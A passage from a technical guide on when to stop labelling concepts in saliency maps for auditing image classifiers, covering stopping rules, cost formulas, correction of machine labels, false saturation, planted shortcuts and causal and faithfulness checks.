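$$vD > C.$$

For the ambulance and van study, the formula for expected discoveries gives these figures:

| Round | Pictures in all | Expected new concepts | Dollars per new concept |
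|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 240 | 2.1 | 88 |
| 7 | 280 | 1.6 | 114 |
| 8 | 320 | 1.2 | 150 |
| 9 | 360 | 0.9 | 195 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.7 | 255 |

The cost of finding a new concept rises by about 30% with each round. Researchers who value a concept at 100 dollars should stop after the sixth round, while those who value it at 1,000 dollars should continue until they have labelled 600 pictures.

Mathematicians call this a one-stage look-ahead rule because it compares stopping now with stopping after one more stage. According to the textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, continuing when the rule calls for it is always right if a best rule exists, but stopping when it calls for it can be premature. In the chapter's example, the payoff is 1 now, 0 after one stage, 2 after two stages and 0 from then on. Following the rule means stopping immediately with 1, although waiting two stages would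 bring 2.

An auditor who needs to label 372 pictures to test five hypotheses gains little from going from 200 to 240, because the tests will still be too weak. If the auditor judges each round separately, the work may never seem worthwhile. The auditor should instead compare the value of the finished tests with the cost of all five remaining rounds, about 920 dollars.

The rule is safe for what the chapter calls monotone problems, where once one more stage is not worth its cost, no later stage will be, whatever happens in the meantime. Listing concepts is nearly monotone, because new ones tend to become rarer while the cost per round stays the same. But a round with surprising results can change the estimate of how many concepts are missing.

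*A Poisson Fishing Model* (Ferguson, 1994) analyses this complication for fishing in a lake. If the unknown number of fish follows a Poisson distribution, the number caught so far gives no information about the number left, and the best plan is to stop at a time fixed in advance. If it follows the more variable negative binomial distribution, each catch raises the expected number of remaining fish. The problem is then no longer monotone, and some rules do better than the look-ahead rule. The same may be true of concepts, since a picture collection that keeps producing rare concepts probably contains many more. A cautious researcher could therefore stop only when the marginal rule's stopping condition is met after two consecutive rounds, which adds one extra round.

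### Rasmussen and Starr's rule for new species

Rasmussen and Starr applied this reasoning to biologists looking for species in *Optimal and Adaptive Stopping in the Search for New Species* (1979). As Ferguson describes their model, every observation is an independent random draw from a very large population and costs the same amount $c$. The reward $g(K)$ depends only on the number of species found, $K$, and each additional species is worth no more than the one before. If $u$ is the probability that the next observation belongs to an unseen species, the best rule is to stop as soon as

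$$[g(K+1)-g(K)]\,u \le c.$$

The left side is the value of one more species times the chance of finding it. Nobody knows $u$ in practice, so Rasmussen and Starr replace it with the Good–Turing estimate, which is 1 minus sample coverage. In their numerical calculations, this version did nearly as well as the rule that uses the true $u$.

For explanation annotation, an observation is one image-concept pair. Sample coverage in the ambulance and van study is 98%, so $u$ is about 0.02. An image costs 4.60 dollars, including its share of the checking, and yields three pairs on average, so each pair costs about 1.53 dollars. Labelling is worthwhile if a new concept is worth more than 1.53/0.02, or about 77 dollars. The table above gives a higher threshold of 88 dollars for the sixth round because new concepts become rarer during the round.

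The model fits pictures only roughly, because concepts in the same picture are not independent draws. Researchers also pay for a whole round at a time, but Ferguson notes that Banerjee and Sinha extended the rule to batches in 1985.

The assumption about rewards is more troublesome. For a developer looking for shortcuts, the 61st concept may be a watermark that matters more than the first 60 together. Alsmeyer and Irle, in *Optimal strategies for discovering new species in continuous time*, allow a different reward for each species, but as Ferguson points out, they assume that the searcher knows which species have which rewards. The developer doesn't know this, because the purpose of the search is to find it out.

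Estimates of $u$ can also mislead in a particular study. Starr (1979) examined a related class of predictors, which use some additional observations made after the original search. These predictors are right on average, but they can be strongly negatively correlated with the actual chance of a discovery given what the searcher has already found. This is probably because finding a rare concept increases the number of concepts seen once, which raises the estimate, but leaves one fewer to find. The rule is therefore little better than chance when the expected value of a round is close to its cost.

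### A cost formula from active learning

The marginal rule needs a value for $v$, and active learning offers a way to think about it. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues add up the cost of a classifier's mistakes and the cost of the labels used to train it:

$$\text{total cost} = (1-a)\,m\,n + j\,l$$

where $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, $m$ the cost of one mistake, $n$ the number of predictions it will make in its lifetime, $j$ the number of labels and $l$ the cost of one label. They adapted the formula from Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn, who argued in *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (2007) that nobody can decide when to stop without first deciding what errors and labels cost. Their version used a single abstract number for the relative cost of labels, while the newer one gives a result in money.

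Pullar-Strecker and colleagues compared 13 stopping criteria on nine datasets, repeating each experiment with 30 random splits of the data. They calculated which criterion gave the lowest total cost at different prices for labels and mistakes. In the main tests, the stabilizing-predictions rule was the most reliable when the two costs were balanced. When labels were cheap compared with mistakes, rules that stopped later, such as waiting until no prediction changes between two rounds, did better. Only six of the 13 criteria triggered a stop in every main test. The ranking also depended on the type of classifier. With neural networks, the stabilizing-predictions rule never triggered a stop on one dataset.

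The choice of stopping rule depends on prices, as two worked examples show. In the first, a program reads 336,000 mammograms, an average mistake costs 10,742 dollars and a radiologist's label costs 13.60 dollars. One percentage point of accuracy is worth about 36 million dollars, enough to buy more than 2.5 million labels, and rules that stop late performed best. In the second, an advertiser makes 2,000 predictions, a mistake costs 20 dollars and a label costs one dollar. A percentage point is worth 400 labels, and rules that stop near the point where accuracy levels off were preferable.

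Only the formula carries over to explanation annotation. Training labels improve a classifier directly, but a label on an explanation prevents mistakes only if it reveals a fault that someone then fixes. A rough value for a new concept is therefore

$$v = q\,e\,n\,m$$

where $q$ is the chance that the concept turns out to be a shortcut someone can fix, and $e$ is the share of predictions that such a shortcut would spoil.

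Each unseen concept in the ambulance and van study appears in an estimated 0.67% of pictures. Suppose that 3% of such concepts are shortcuts, and that a shortcut spoils one in ten of the predictions on pictures where it appears, so that $e$ is 0.067%. Using the same guesses for three different models gives very different values:

| Model | Predictions | Dollars per mistake | Dollars per new concept |
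|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 2,000 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Ambulances and vans (invented) | 1,000,000 | 5 | 100 |
| Mammograms | 336,000 | 10,742 | 72,500 |

At the crowd's prices, the advertiser should not pay for another round, and the hospital should continue until there are almost no concepts left to find. The guesses for $q$ and $e$ could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but because discoveries fall by about 23% per round, a tenfold change in value moves the stopping point by only about nine rounds, or 360 pictures.

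### The decision after 200 pictures

The researchers in the ambulance and van study can now put a price on every target:

| Target | More pictures | Worker-hours |
|---|---|---|
| List mechanisms with a V of at least 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Settle the top five | At least 120 | 16.8 |
| Find 95% of the estimated list | 143 | 20.0 |
| Test five named hypotheses | 172 | 24.1 |
| See a shortcut in 1% of either class | 398 | 55.7 |

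A researcher who wants only the strong mechanisms can stop labelling, because the study has passed the minimum for this purpose and the concepts still missing are too rare to affect the result. Finding them would have almost no value for this researcher, so even a cheap round is not worth running.

If the report needs a settled top five, one more round cannot satisfy the stability rule, so the researchers should decide on three rounds together, at a cost of 552 dollars. The coverage rule and the rule of stopping when fewer than one discovery is predicted would also end the labelling at 320 pictures. Before paying, the researchers should ask whether anyone will act differently if the mirror takes fifth place instead of the sky. If not, they can report a tie and skip the extra rounds.

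A developer looking for rare shortcuts should keep labelling. For a shortcut that appears in 1% of one class's pictures, ten more rounds of random pictures would raise the chance of seeing it from 63% to 95%, at a total cost of $1,840.

Targeting pictures likely to have the watermark can make this search much faster. Suppose the developer suspects that 1% of ambulance pictures have a watermark, and a program flags 5% of all ambulance pictures, including 80% of those with the watermark. About 16% of the flagged pictures then have it, so labelling 18 of them is enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This takes 2.5 worker-hours, compared with 42 for the 299 random ambulance pictures needed for the same chance.

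A developer who doesn't suspect a particular mechanism can still choose pictures where an unusual one is more likely to be at work. The 40 pictures that the top five mechanisms don't cover are the obvious place to start, since looking at them again requires no new labels. The developer can then look at pictures that the model misclassified or only just classified correctly. The developer should record these pictures separately and leave them out of the estimates of V and of the number of unseen concepts, which assume random sampling.

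### Labels made by segmentation models

Software that names the marked areas would remove most of the cost per picture. Balayn and colleagues considered using it in 2021 but decided against it. The segmentation model they tried, DeepLabv3, outlined a whole ambulance as one object and labelled it a bus, but they needed separate labels for parts such as the stripes and flashing lights.

Newer models can find smaller parts. Hinns and Martens used one called DINO-X to outline parts such as a zebra's mane, hooves and eyes. For each picture, their method averages the saliency values inside each outline and ranks the parts by that average. It then combines the ranks from many pictures in a Segment Attribution Table.

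They tested whether such a table would reveal a known shortcut. They added watermarks to a varying share of the zebra pictures in a training set of horses and zebras, and trained a separate network on each version. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence when at least 15% of the zebra pictures had one. The networks' accuracy on clean and watermarked test pictures hardly differed until the share exceeded 25%, so an accuracy test would have missed the shortcut at lower shares.

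However, the test was easier than a real search. The researchers had included "watermark" in the list of twelve parts the software looked for, and every picture they used to compute the tables contained one. A developer who did not suspect a watermark would not have listed it or had a set of watermarked pictures. The result therefore supports using the tables to check a suspected shortcut, but provides little evidence about whether they can reveal an unexpected one.

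The tables also helped compare two versions of a model. Hinns and Martens trained one network on pictures of actions in typical surroundings, such as climbing on rock, and another on a more varied set. The second network gave more weight to the person in all three actions they examined. But the person was the most influential part in only one of the six tables, which suggests that both networks still relied heavily on the background.

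Segmentation errors can distort these results. Hinns and Martens mention wrong names, missed objects and outlines that cover a whole object instead of its parts. Giving the software a list of parts helps, but requires expert oversight. In one of their two ways of combining pictures, a part that the software misses gets the lowest rank, so an easily detected part can look more important than one that is hard to detect.

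Machines also recognise some concepts much better than others, as SigLIP did in the neuron study. A good average would not guarantee good recognition of the particular concept an auditor cares about.

### Correcting machine labels with human checks

Researchers can use imperfect machine labels without trusting them, by having people label a random subset of the same pictures. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference uses the differences between the two sets of labels to correct the machine's result. For the share of pictures that contain a concept, the estimate is

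$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)$$

where $f$ is the machine's label, $y$ the human label, $N$ the number of pictures the machine labels and $n$ the number people check. Both labels are 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent.

Suppose a machine finds a stripe in 72% of 5,000 ambulance pictures. People check its labels on another 200 pictures, drawn at random from the same collection, and find that it missed a stripe in eight and reported a stripe that wasn't there in two. The correction is (8 − 2)/200, or 3 percentage points, so the estimate rises to 75%. The researchers can correct the share for the vans in the same way and compute V from the corrected shares.

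The variance of the estimate has two parts:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-f)}{n}$$

The first part almost disappears when the machine labels thousands of pictures. The second depends on how often the machine and the people disagree. If they nearly always agree, $y-f$ is nearly always zero, and a small number of checks is enough. The following figures assume that the true share is 75% and that the machine labels 5,000 pictures:

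| Machine's error rate | 95% interval with 200 checks | Checks needed for ±5 points | Worker-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±3.3 points | 81 | 11.3 |
| 15% | ±5.5 points | 243 | 34.0 |
| 25% | ±7.0 points | 407 | 57.0 |
| No machine labels | ±6.0 points | 289 | 40.5 |

(The errors are 4% missed and 1% imagined stripes in the first row, 10% and 5% in the second, and 15% and 10% in the third.)

Using an accurate machine saves almost three quarters of the human work, but using one that is wrong a quarter of the time gives a worse result than human labels alone. A refinement of the method avoids this by giving the machine's labels a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how closely they follow the human labels in the checked pictures.

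When a machine does the labelling, researchers have to decide when to stop checking its labels. After each round of checks, they can recompute the interval and stop once it is narrow enough for their purpose. Finding no machine mistakes so far is as weak a reason to stop as a run of pictures with no new concept. The checkers should not see the machine's answers, which could influence their own. Their labels also need to be good, because the method treats them as correct, and any mistakes the checkers make consistently will carry over into the results.

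The correction works separately for each concept, and only for concepts someone has named. Checkers who answer only "is there a stripe?" will not report a watermark, so they should give free-form labels to at least some pictures, as annotators do. If a watermark appears in 1% of ambulance pictures, the 81 checks that are enough for the stripe still have a 44% chance of missing it entirely. A developer looking for such a watermark still needs free-form human labels on about 299 ambulance pictures, however accurate the machine is on stripes, unless a machine can flag likely candidates.

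## When labelling appears saturated but is not

The stopping rules so far only compare labels with other labels. If the pictures, maps or annotators leave something out in every round, the ranking settles and new concepts become rare, just as they would in a complete study. Researchers can also create false saturation by choosing the stopping rule after seeing the results.

### Pictures that are too much alike

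If every ambulance picture comes from one city, annotators soon run out of new concepts to name, and labelling is saturated for that city only. Repeated backgrounds or camera angles are likely signs of this, as are concepts that hardly vary, such as an orange stripe on every ambulance. Labelling a round of pictures from another source tests whether the list of concepts also covers ambulances elsewhere.

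In 2023, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues measured how much the choice of pictures affects an explanation (*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*). They explained one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103 pictures), two collections already labelled with objects and their parts. For each collection, they fitted a simple model that predicted the network's output from the labelled concepts, then listed the concepts with the largest weights.

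For hockey arenas, the ADE20k list was grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, while the Pascal list was plaything and road. The researchers printed such lists for ten randomly chosen scenes. The two lists had nothing in common for two of the scenes and shared at most two concepts for the rest. A second method, which names individual neurons, gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the dataset, such as "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal for the same neuron.

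Some of this comes from vocabulary, because a method can't name an ice rink if nobody has labelled one. A third test largely avoids that problem. For each of 32 concepts, the researchers used each collection separately to compute the direction in the network's internal activity that separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it. The average similarity between directions for the same concept was below 0.1, where 1 would mean they were identical.

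Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the content of the pictures is responsible. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. A random sample of 300 pictures would include about 36 with dogs if drawn from Pascal, but only one or two if drawn from ADE20k, with a 22% chance of none. Both collections have thousands of pictures, so a shortage of labels is probably not the cause. The researchers advise using pictures that resemble the ones the model was trained on.

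### Maps that leave out what the model uses

If the saliency map regularly misses a feature the model uses, annotators will never name it, however many pictures they label. One warning sign is a marked area with nothing to name, but a map can look sensible and still be incomplete. The most direct check is to plant a known feature and see whether the map marks it.

Soilis stamped text on the pedestrian pictures and trained a separate network on each of four versions of the dataset. All four networks reached at least 98.98% test accuracy, so they had almost certainly learned to use the stamps. Annotators then labelled 200 pictures per network.

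| Test | Stamp on women | Stamp on men | Strongest results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Date | Date and time | "Hour" 0.93, "minute" 0.93 |
| Colour | White date | Yellow date | "Yellow year" 0.96, "yellow" 0.94 |
| City | Half date; half date, time and city | Half date and time; half date and city | "City AND NOT hour" 0.46, "city AND hour" 0.45 |
| Colour and time | Half white date; half yellow date and time | Half yellow date; half white date and time | "Yellow hour" 0.60, "yellow minute" 0.60 |

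The city test resembles the odd-or-even example from Yeh and colleagues. A city name appears on half the women and half the men, and so does a time, so only the combination of the two identifies the class. Even with perfect maps, "city AND NOT hour" would have a V of about 0.58, so 0.46 is a respectable result. But a study that combines only individually significant concepts, as Balayn and colleagues did, could miss this mechanism at any sample size.

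In the time test, the maps often failed to mark the date on the pictures of women. "Day" reached a V of only 0.24 and came 39th. More labels of the same maps would have given a more precise measurement of what the maps mark, but would not have raised V. Suppose the maps mark the date in 60% of one class's pictures and 36% of the other's, which gives a V of 0.24. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.11 to 0.37 with 200 pictures, and from about 0.23 to 0.25 with 20,000.

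The maps may not have been wrong, however. Both stamps contain a date, but only one contains a time, so the time separates the classes and the date doesn't. Soilis noticed that the maps of women seemed to highlight the place where the time would have been, where annotators had nothing to name, and concluded that the network checks whether a time is present. When Soilis added absences to the table, "NOT hour" had a V of 0.93.

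That figure is not independent evidence, because V measures the strength of an association and is always the same for a concept and its absence. The column gives a plausible description of the women's class, but only testing the network on an edited picture could show whether it responds to the missing time.

Some features are even harder to name. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on planted signals and tested three types of explanation, including maps of important pixels. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know what the signal was, especially if it was something like a blurred background. Soilis's tests were easier in this respect because Soilis and the supervising doctoral candidate did the labelling and presumably knew about the stamps.

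### Annotators who tire or repeat familiar words

Tired annotators write less, and they probably leave out small, faint or hard-to-name things first. Suppose that annotators in the ambulance and van study named an average of 3.4, 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6 concepts per picture over the five rounds. The total is still 600 image-concept pairs, but part of the decline in new concepts now comes from annotators writing less. If rested annotators would have named six more concepts once each, the Chao2 estimate would be 86 concepts instead of 69.

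Labelling can also appear saturated because people reuse familiar words. Someone who has already typed "stripe" 80 times may also use it for a strip of reflective tape, and a menu of earlier answers makes this more tempting.

Long lists of concepts can also make annotators miss concepts that are present. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked most of them to tick which concepts from a list were present in a picture. With eight concepts on the list, people recognised 71.7% of those present. With 16 they recognised 61.0%, and with 32 they recognised 56.8%. The median time per picture rose from 17.4 to 46.2 seconds, but the time per listed concept fell from 2.2 to 1.4 seconds. Each person saw only ten pictures, so this is evidence about long lists, not fatigue. If a study adds every new concept to the list, annotators may overlook more concepts in later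 rounds.

Researchers should record the number of concepts and the time per picture in every round. If both fall while a few words make up a growing share of the answers, researchers can mix ten pictures from the first round into the next one without telling the annotators. Since the pictures are the same, a smaller set of labels the second time suggests that the annotators have changed how they label.

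### Rules chosen after seeing the curve

Someone who waits until the results are in can nearly always find a rule that allows them to stop. The ambulance and van study offers several after 200 pictures:

| Possible rule | Result after 200 pictures | Stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Same top five as in the previous round | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| Mean change in V below 0.05 | 0.034 | Yes |
| Sample coverage of at least 95% | 98% | Yes |
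| Largest change in V below 0.05 | 0.06 | No |
| Kendall's tau of at least 0.9 | 0.8 | No |
| Fewer than one new concept expected next round | 2.1 | No |

Each rule is defensible, and a reader who sees only one of the first three would think the study was finished. An unexplained threshold such as 0.035 is suspicious, as is a rule that does not match the study's stated target. The best protection is to record the rule, with a date, before the first round. Researchers who did not do this can report all the measures they looked at, then apply the chosen rule unchanged to a fresh sample.

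### Stable association and causal use

Even with varied pictures, good maps and careful annotators, a stable V shows only that a concept and a prediction occur together. Soilis also trained a network on pedestrian pictures in which all the men faced the camera and all the women faced away. From 300 labelled pictures, "hair" had a V of 0.71 for women, while "neck" had 0.61 and "cheek" 0.48 for men. These labels fit the planted bias, but they do not show whether the network uses hair, skin, facial features or the overall outline of a person seen from behind. Labelling another 300 pictures with the same bias would not answer that question.

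A concept can also be harder to recognise than the class it is used to explain, which makes it an unlikely basis for the prediction. Ramaswamy and colleagues examined explanations of the class "bathroom" based on toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. They trained simple classifiers on a network's internal features to recognise each concept, and compared their scores with the original model's score for "bathroom". On a scale up to 100, "bathroom" scored 43.3, "toilet" 39.9 and the other four between 9.6 and 18.8. It is therefore doubtful that the model detects a screen door and infers a bathroom from it, although it may respond to some part of the door that nobody labelled.

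A 2026 study by Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tests whether concepts can account for a model's output. It covers concepts that software finds in a network's last layer, so its numbers do not carry over to people's labels. For each class, Kumar and Ahuja multiply the concept scores by their stated importance, add them up and convert the totals into probabilities. They then compare these with the model's own:

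$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\left|p_i-\hat p_i\right|$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability for class $i$ and $\hat p_i$ the one rebuilt from the concepts. An error of 0 means that the probabilities are identical, and 1 means that they do not overlap at all. The published result averages this over the test pictures.

They first checked the measure. A perfect explanation, taken from the weights of the network's last layer, had an error of 0, while random concepts with random importance had an error of 0.883. The completeness test from Yeh and colleagues failed the same check. Its extra network reproduced the model's predicted class for 9% of pictures with the perfect explanation and 98% with the random one. A high score may therefore reflect what the extra network learned, regardless of the concepts. Researchers who estimate completeness with a decision tree can guard against this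 by shuffling the rows of concepts among the pictures. Completeness on new pictures should then fall to about zero.

Kumar and Ahuja tested seven explanation methods on object recognition, and the compatible ones also on predicting facial attributes and estimating age. They found none of the methods faithful. In object recognition, with five concepts per class, the errors ranged from 0.195 to 0.932. One method, ICE, agreed with the model's predicted class in 98.9% of pictures but had an error of 0.628 because it got the other probabilities badly wrong. Adding concepts barely helped four of the methods or made them worse on at least one measure. Two others improved steadily and then levelled off. A flat curve can mean that a method has reached its limit, even if much of the model's behaviour remains unexplained.

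This standard is strict for an auditor who only wants to know why a model outputs "ambulance" instead of "van", but more appropriate for someone who claims to have described the model's behaviour as a whole.

### Adding a causal graph to the labels

Some associations disappear when researchers compare pictures that are alike in other respects. Take the 100 invented pictures from the first table for Cramér's V, and suppose that annotators also recorded "orange":

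| Concepts | Pictures | Predicted ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe and orange | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Stripe, no orange | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Orange, no stripe | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| Neither | 45 | 9 (20%) |

The model predicts "ambulance" for 73% of the pictures with orange and 31% of those without, which gives "orange" a V of 0.42. But orange makes no difference among pictures with a stripe or among pictures without one. The colour only looks important because most stripes are orange. The stripe is a confounder, something that affects both the colour and the prediction.

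In 2022, Biswas, Corti and colleagues, in *CHIME*, applied this reasoning to crowd labels. Their method has four steps:

1. Crowd workers see SmoothGrad maps and name objects, parts, colours and shapes.
2. The researchers draw a causal graph for each class, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. They either use a template, in which objects cause colours and shapes and all three affect the prediction, or let an algorithm infer the direction of each arrow from the data.
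3. A linear regression estimates how much the prediction would change if a concept were present instead of absent, with its confounders held constant.
4. The results answer what-if questions, such as whether the model would still predict "bedroom" if the bed were red.

With the template, the regression controls for the object when estimating the effect of a colour, but not for the colour when estimating the effect of the object, because part of the object's influence may pass through its colour.

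Biswas and colleagues collected 565 annotations of 275 pictures, with one worker per picture. They tested two networks on kitchen utensils with planted colours and shapes, and on difficult photographs of insects. They conclude that the method can uncover both kinds of planted bias, and that it uncovers colours more easily than shapes. Their results for one of the networks, Inception V3, are mixed. For bronze cutlery on a black background, "light bronze" (0.74) and "black" (0.32) ranked first and second. For fish slices on a green background, green was not among the top five. Blue, which came from a few pictures added as noise, ranked second. A planted rectangle appeared as "square" for one class and "rectangular" for another, but was missing from the top five for the third.

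Other tests give little support for a causal reading. If the strongest concepts are causes, the model should classify pictures that contain them correctly more often than pictures that contain the weakest ones. On average, this held for only 38% to 57% of pictures, depending on the network and the type of graph. The researchers also searched the web for each class's strongest concepts and ran the models on the pictures they found. The expected class came first 34% to 41% of the time and in the top two 68% to 74% of the time. If the models could choose only from the three classes studied in each collection, guessing would achieve 33% and 67%.

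The estimates also depend on the graph. The template and the algorithm sometimes ranked the top concepts very differently, and for one class they produced similar concepts in roughly the opposite order. The template assumes that concepts affect the prediction, so the data cannot be used to test that assumption. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may be too simple, that the labelled concepts may not be the ones the networks use, and that the task may have anchored workers on certain answers.

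Annotators also label only what the map marks, and the map comes from the model. "Stripe" in the table means that the model seemed sensitive to a stripe, which depends partly on the model's calculations and not just on the picture. The regression changes a value in this table but leaves the picture the same. CHIME can therefore remove some misleading associations, but the effects it estimates remain hypotheses about the model.

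### Checks in order of cost

The following costs are for the ambulance and van study, using the earlier invented pay rates and including two hours of checking per batch:

| Check | Pictures to label | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| New images | 40 from another source | 184 dollars |
| New annotators | 40 from earlier rounds | 184 dollars, plus training |
| Second explanation method | 40 from earlier rounds, with new maps | 184 dollars, plus programming |
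| Planted bias | 200, with new maps | 520 dollars, plus training a network |
| Edited images | None | Several hours of skilled work per mechanism |

**New images.** The earlier estimate was 2.1 new concepts in the next 40 pictures. If that is right, the chance of finding six or more is only about 2%, so finding six in 40 pictures from another source would suggest that the original pictures were too narrow. The researchers should also check whether the original top five concepts still cover about 80% of the new pictures.

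**New annotators.** Suppose a new annotator names 110 image-concept pairs in the 40 old images, of which the first annotator had named 88. If the two overlook things independently, the first annotator notices about 80% of the concepts. If both miss the same faint objects, the true figure is lower. Researchers need to merge synonyms before counting, or a difference in wording will look like an omission.

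**A second explanation method** can mark areas that the first one missed. Soilis compared SmoothGrad with LRP, which traces a prediction back through the network's layers, and LIME, which switches parts of the picture on and off. The comparison used pedestrian pictures with a planted box, a planted line or the colour removed from the women's pictures. All three methods captured the box and the line to some extent, but LRP's maps were noisy and LIME's changed considerably with its settings. Soilis judged the maps by eye, so the comparison does not show how often each method would miss something. Areas that only one method marks are the most useful to label. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence, because they may miss the same things.

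**Planted bias.** Planting a known bias in the training data tests the whole procedure, from the maps to the final ranking. The planted feature should be about as common and as visible as the shortcuts the researchers fear, and the annotators should not know what it is. They should also label maps from a network trained without it, because Adebayo and colleagues found that pixel maps can make a model appear to rely on a signal it does not use. A successful test is evidence that the procedure finds similar features, but finding a planted sticker is little evidence that it would find a blur.

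**Editing images** is the only check that tests a mechanism directly in the model under study. The researchers could paint over the stripe on 40 ambulances that the model classified correctly, then paint over an equally large area elsewhere on each vehicle. If the first edit changes 15 predictions and the second changes three, the stripe probably matters. For Soilis's time test, they would add a time to the women's pictures and remove it from the men's. Pasting in a stamp or watermark takes little work, so they can run that version of the test much earlier.

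Removing something is harder. Kumar and Ahuja warn that a deletion may leave traces of a concept or damage other concepts, and that the altered input may be unlike anything the model has learned to handle. A grey patch over an ambulance's stripe could change the prediction because it looks strange. Realistic replacements, such as a plain white panel, reduce this risk. If the prediction stays the same, the model may still use the stripe, because the flashing light alone may be enough to identify the ambulance. The researchers should therefore remove the light alone, and then both together.
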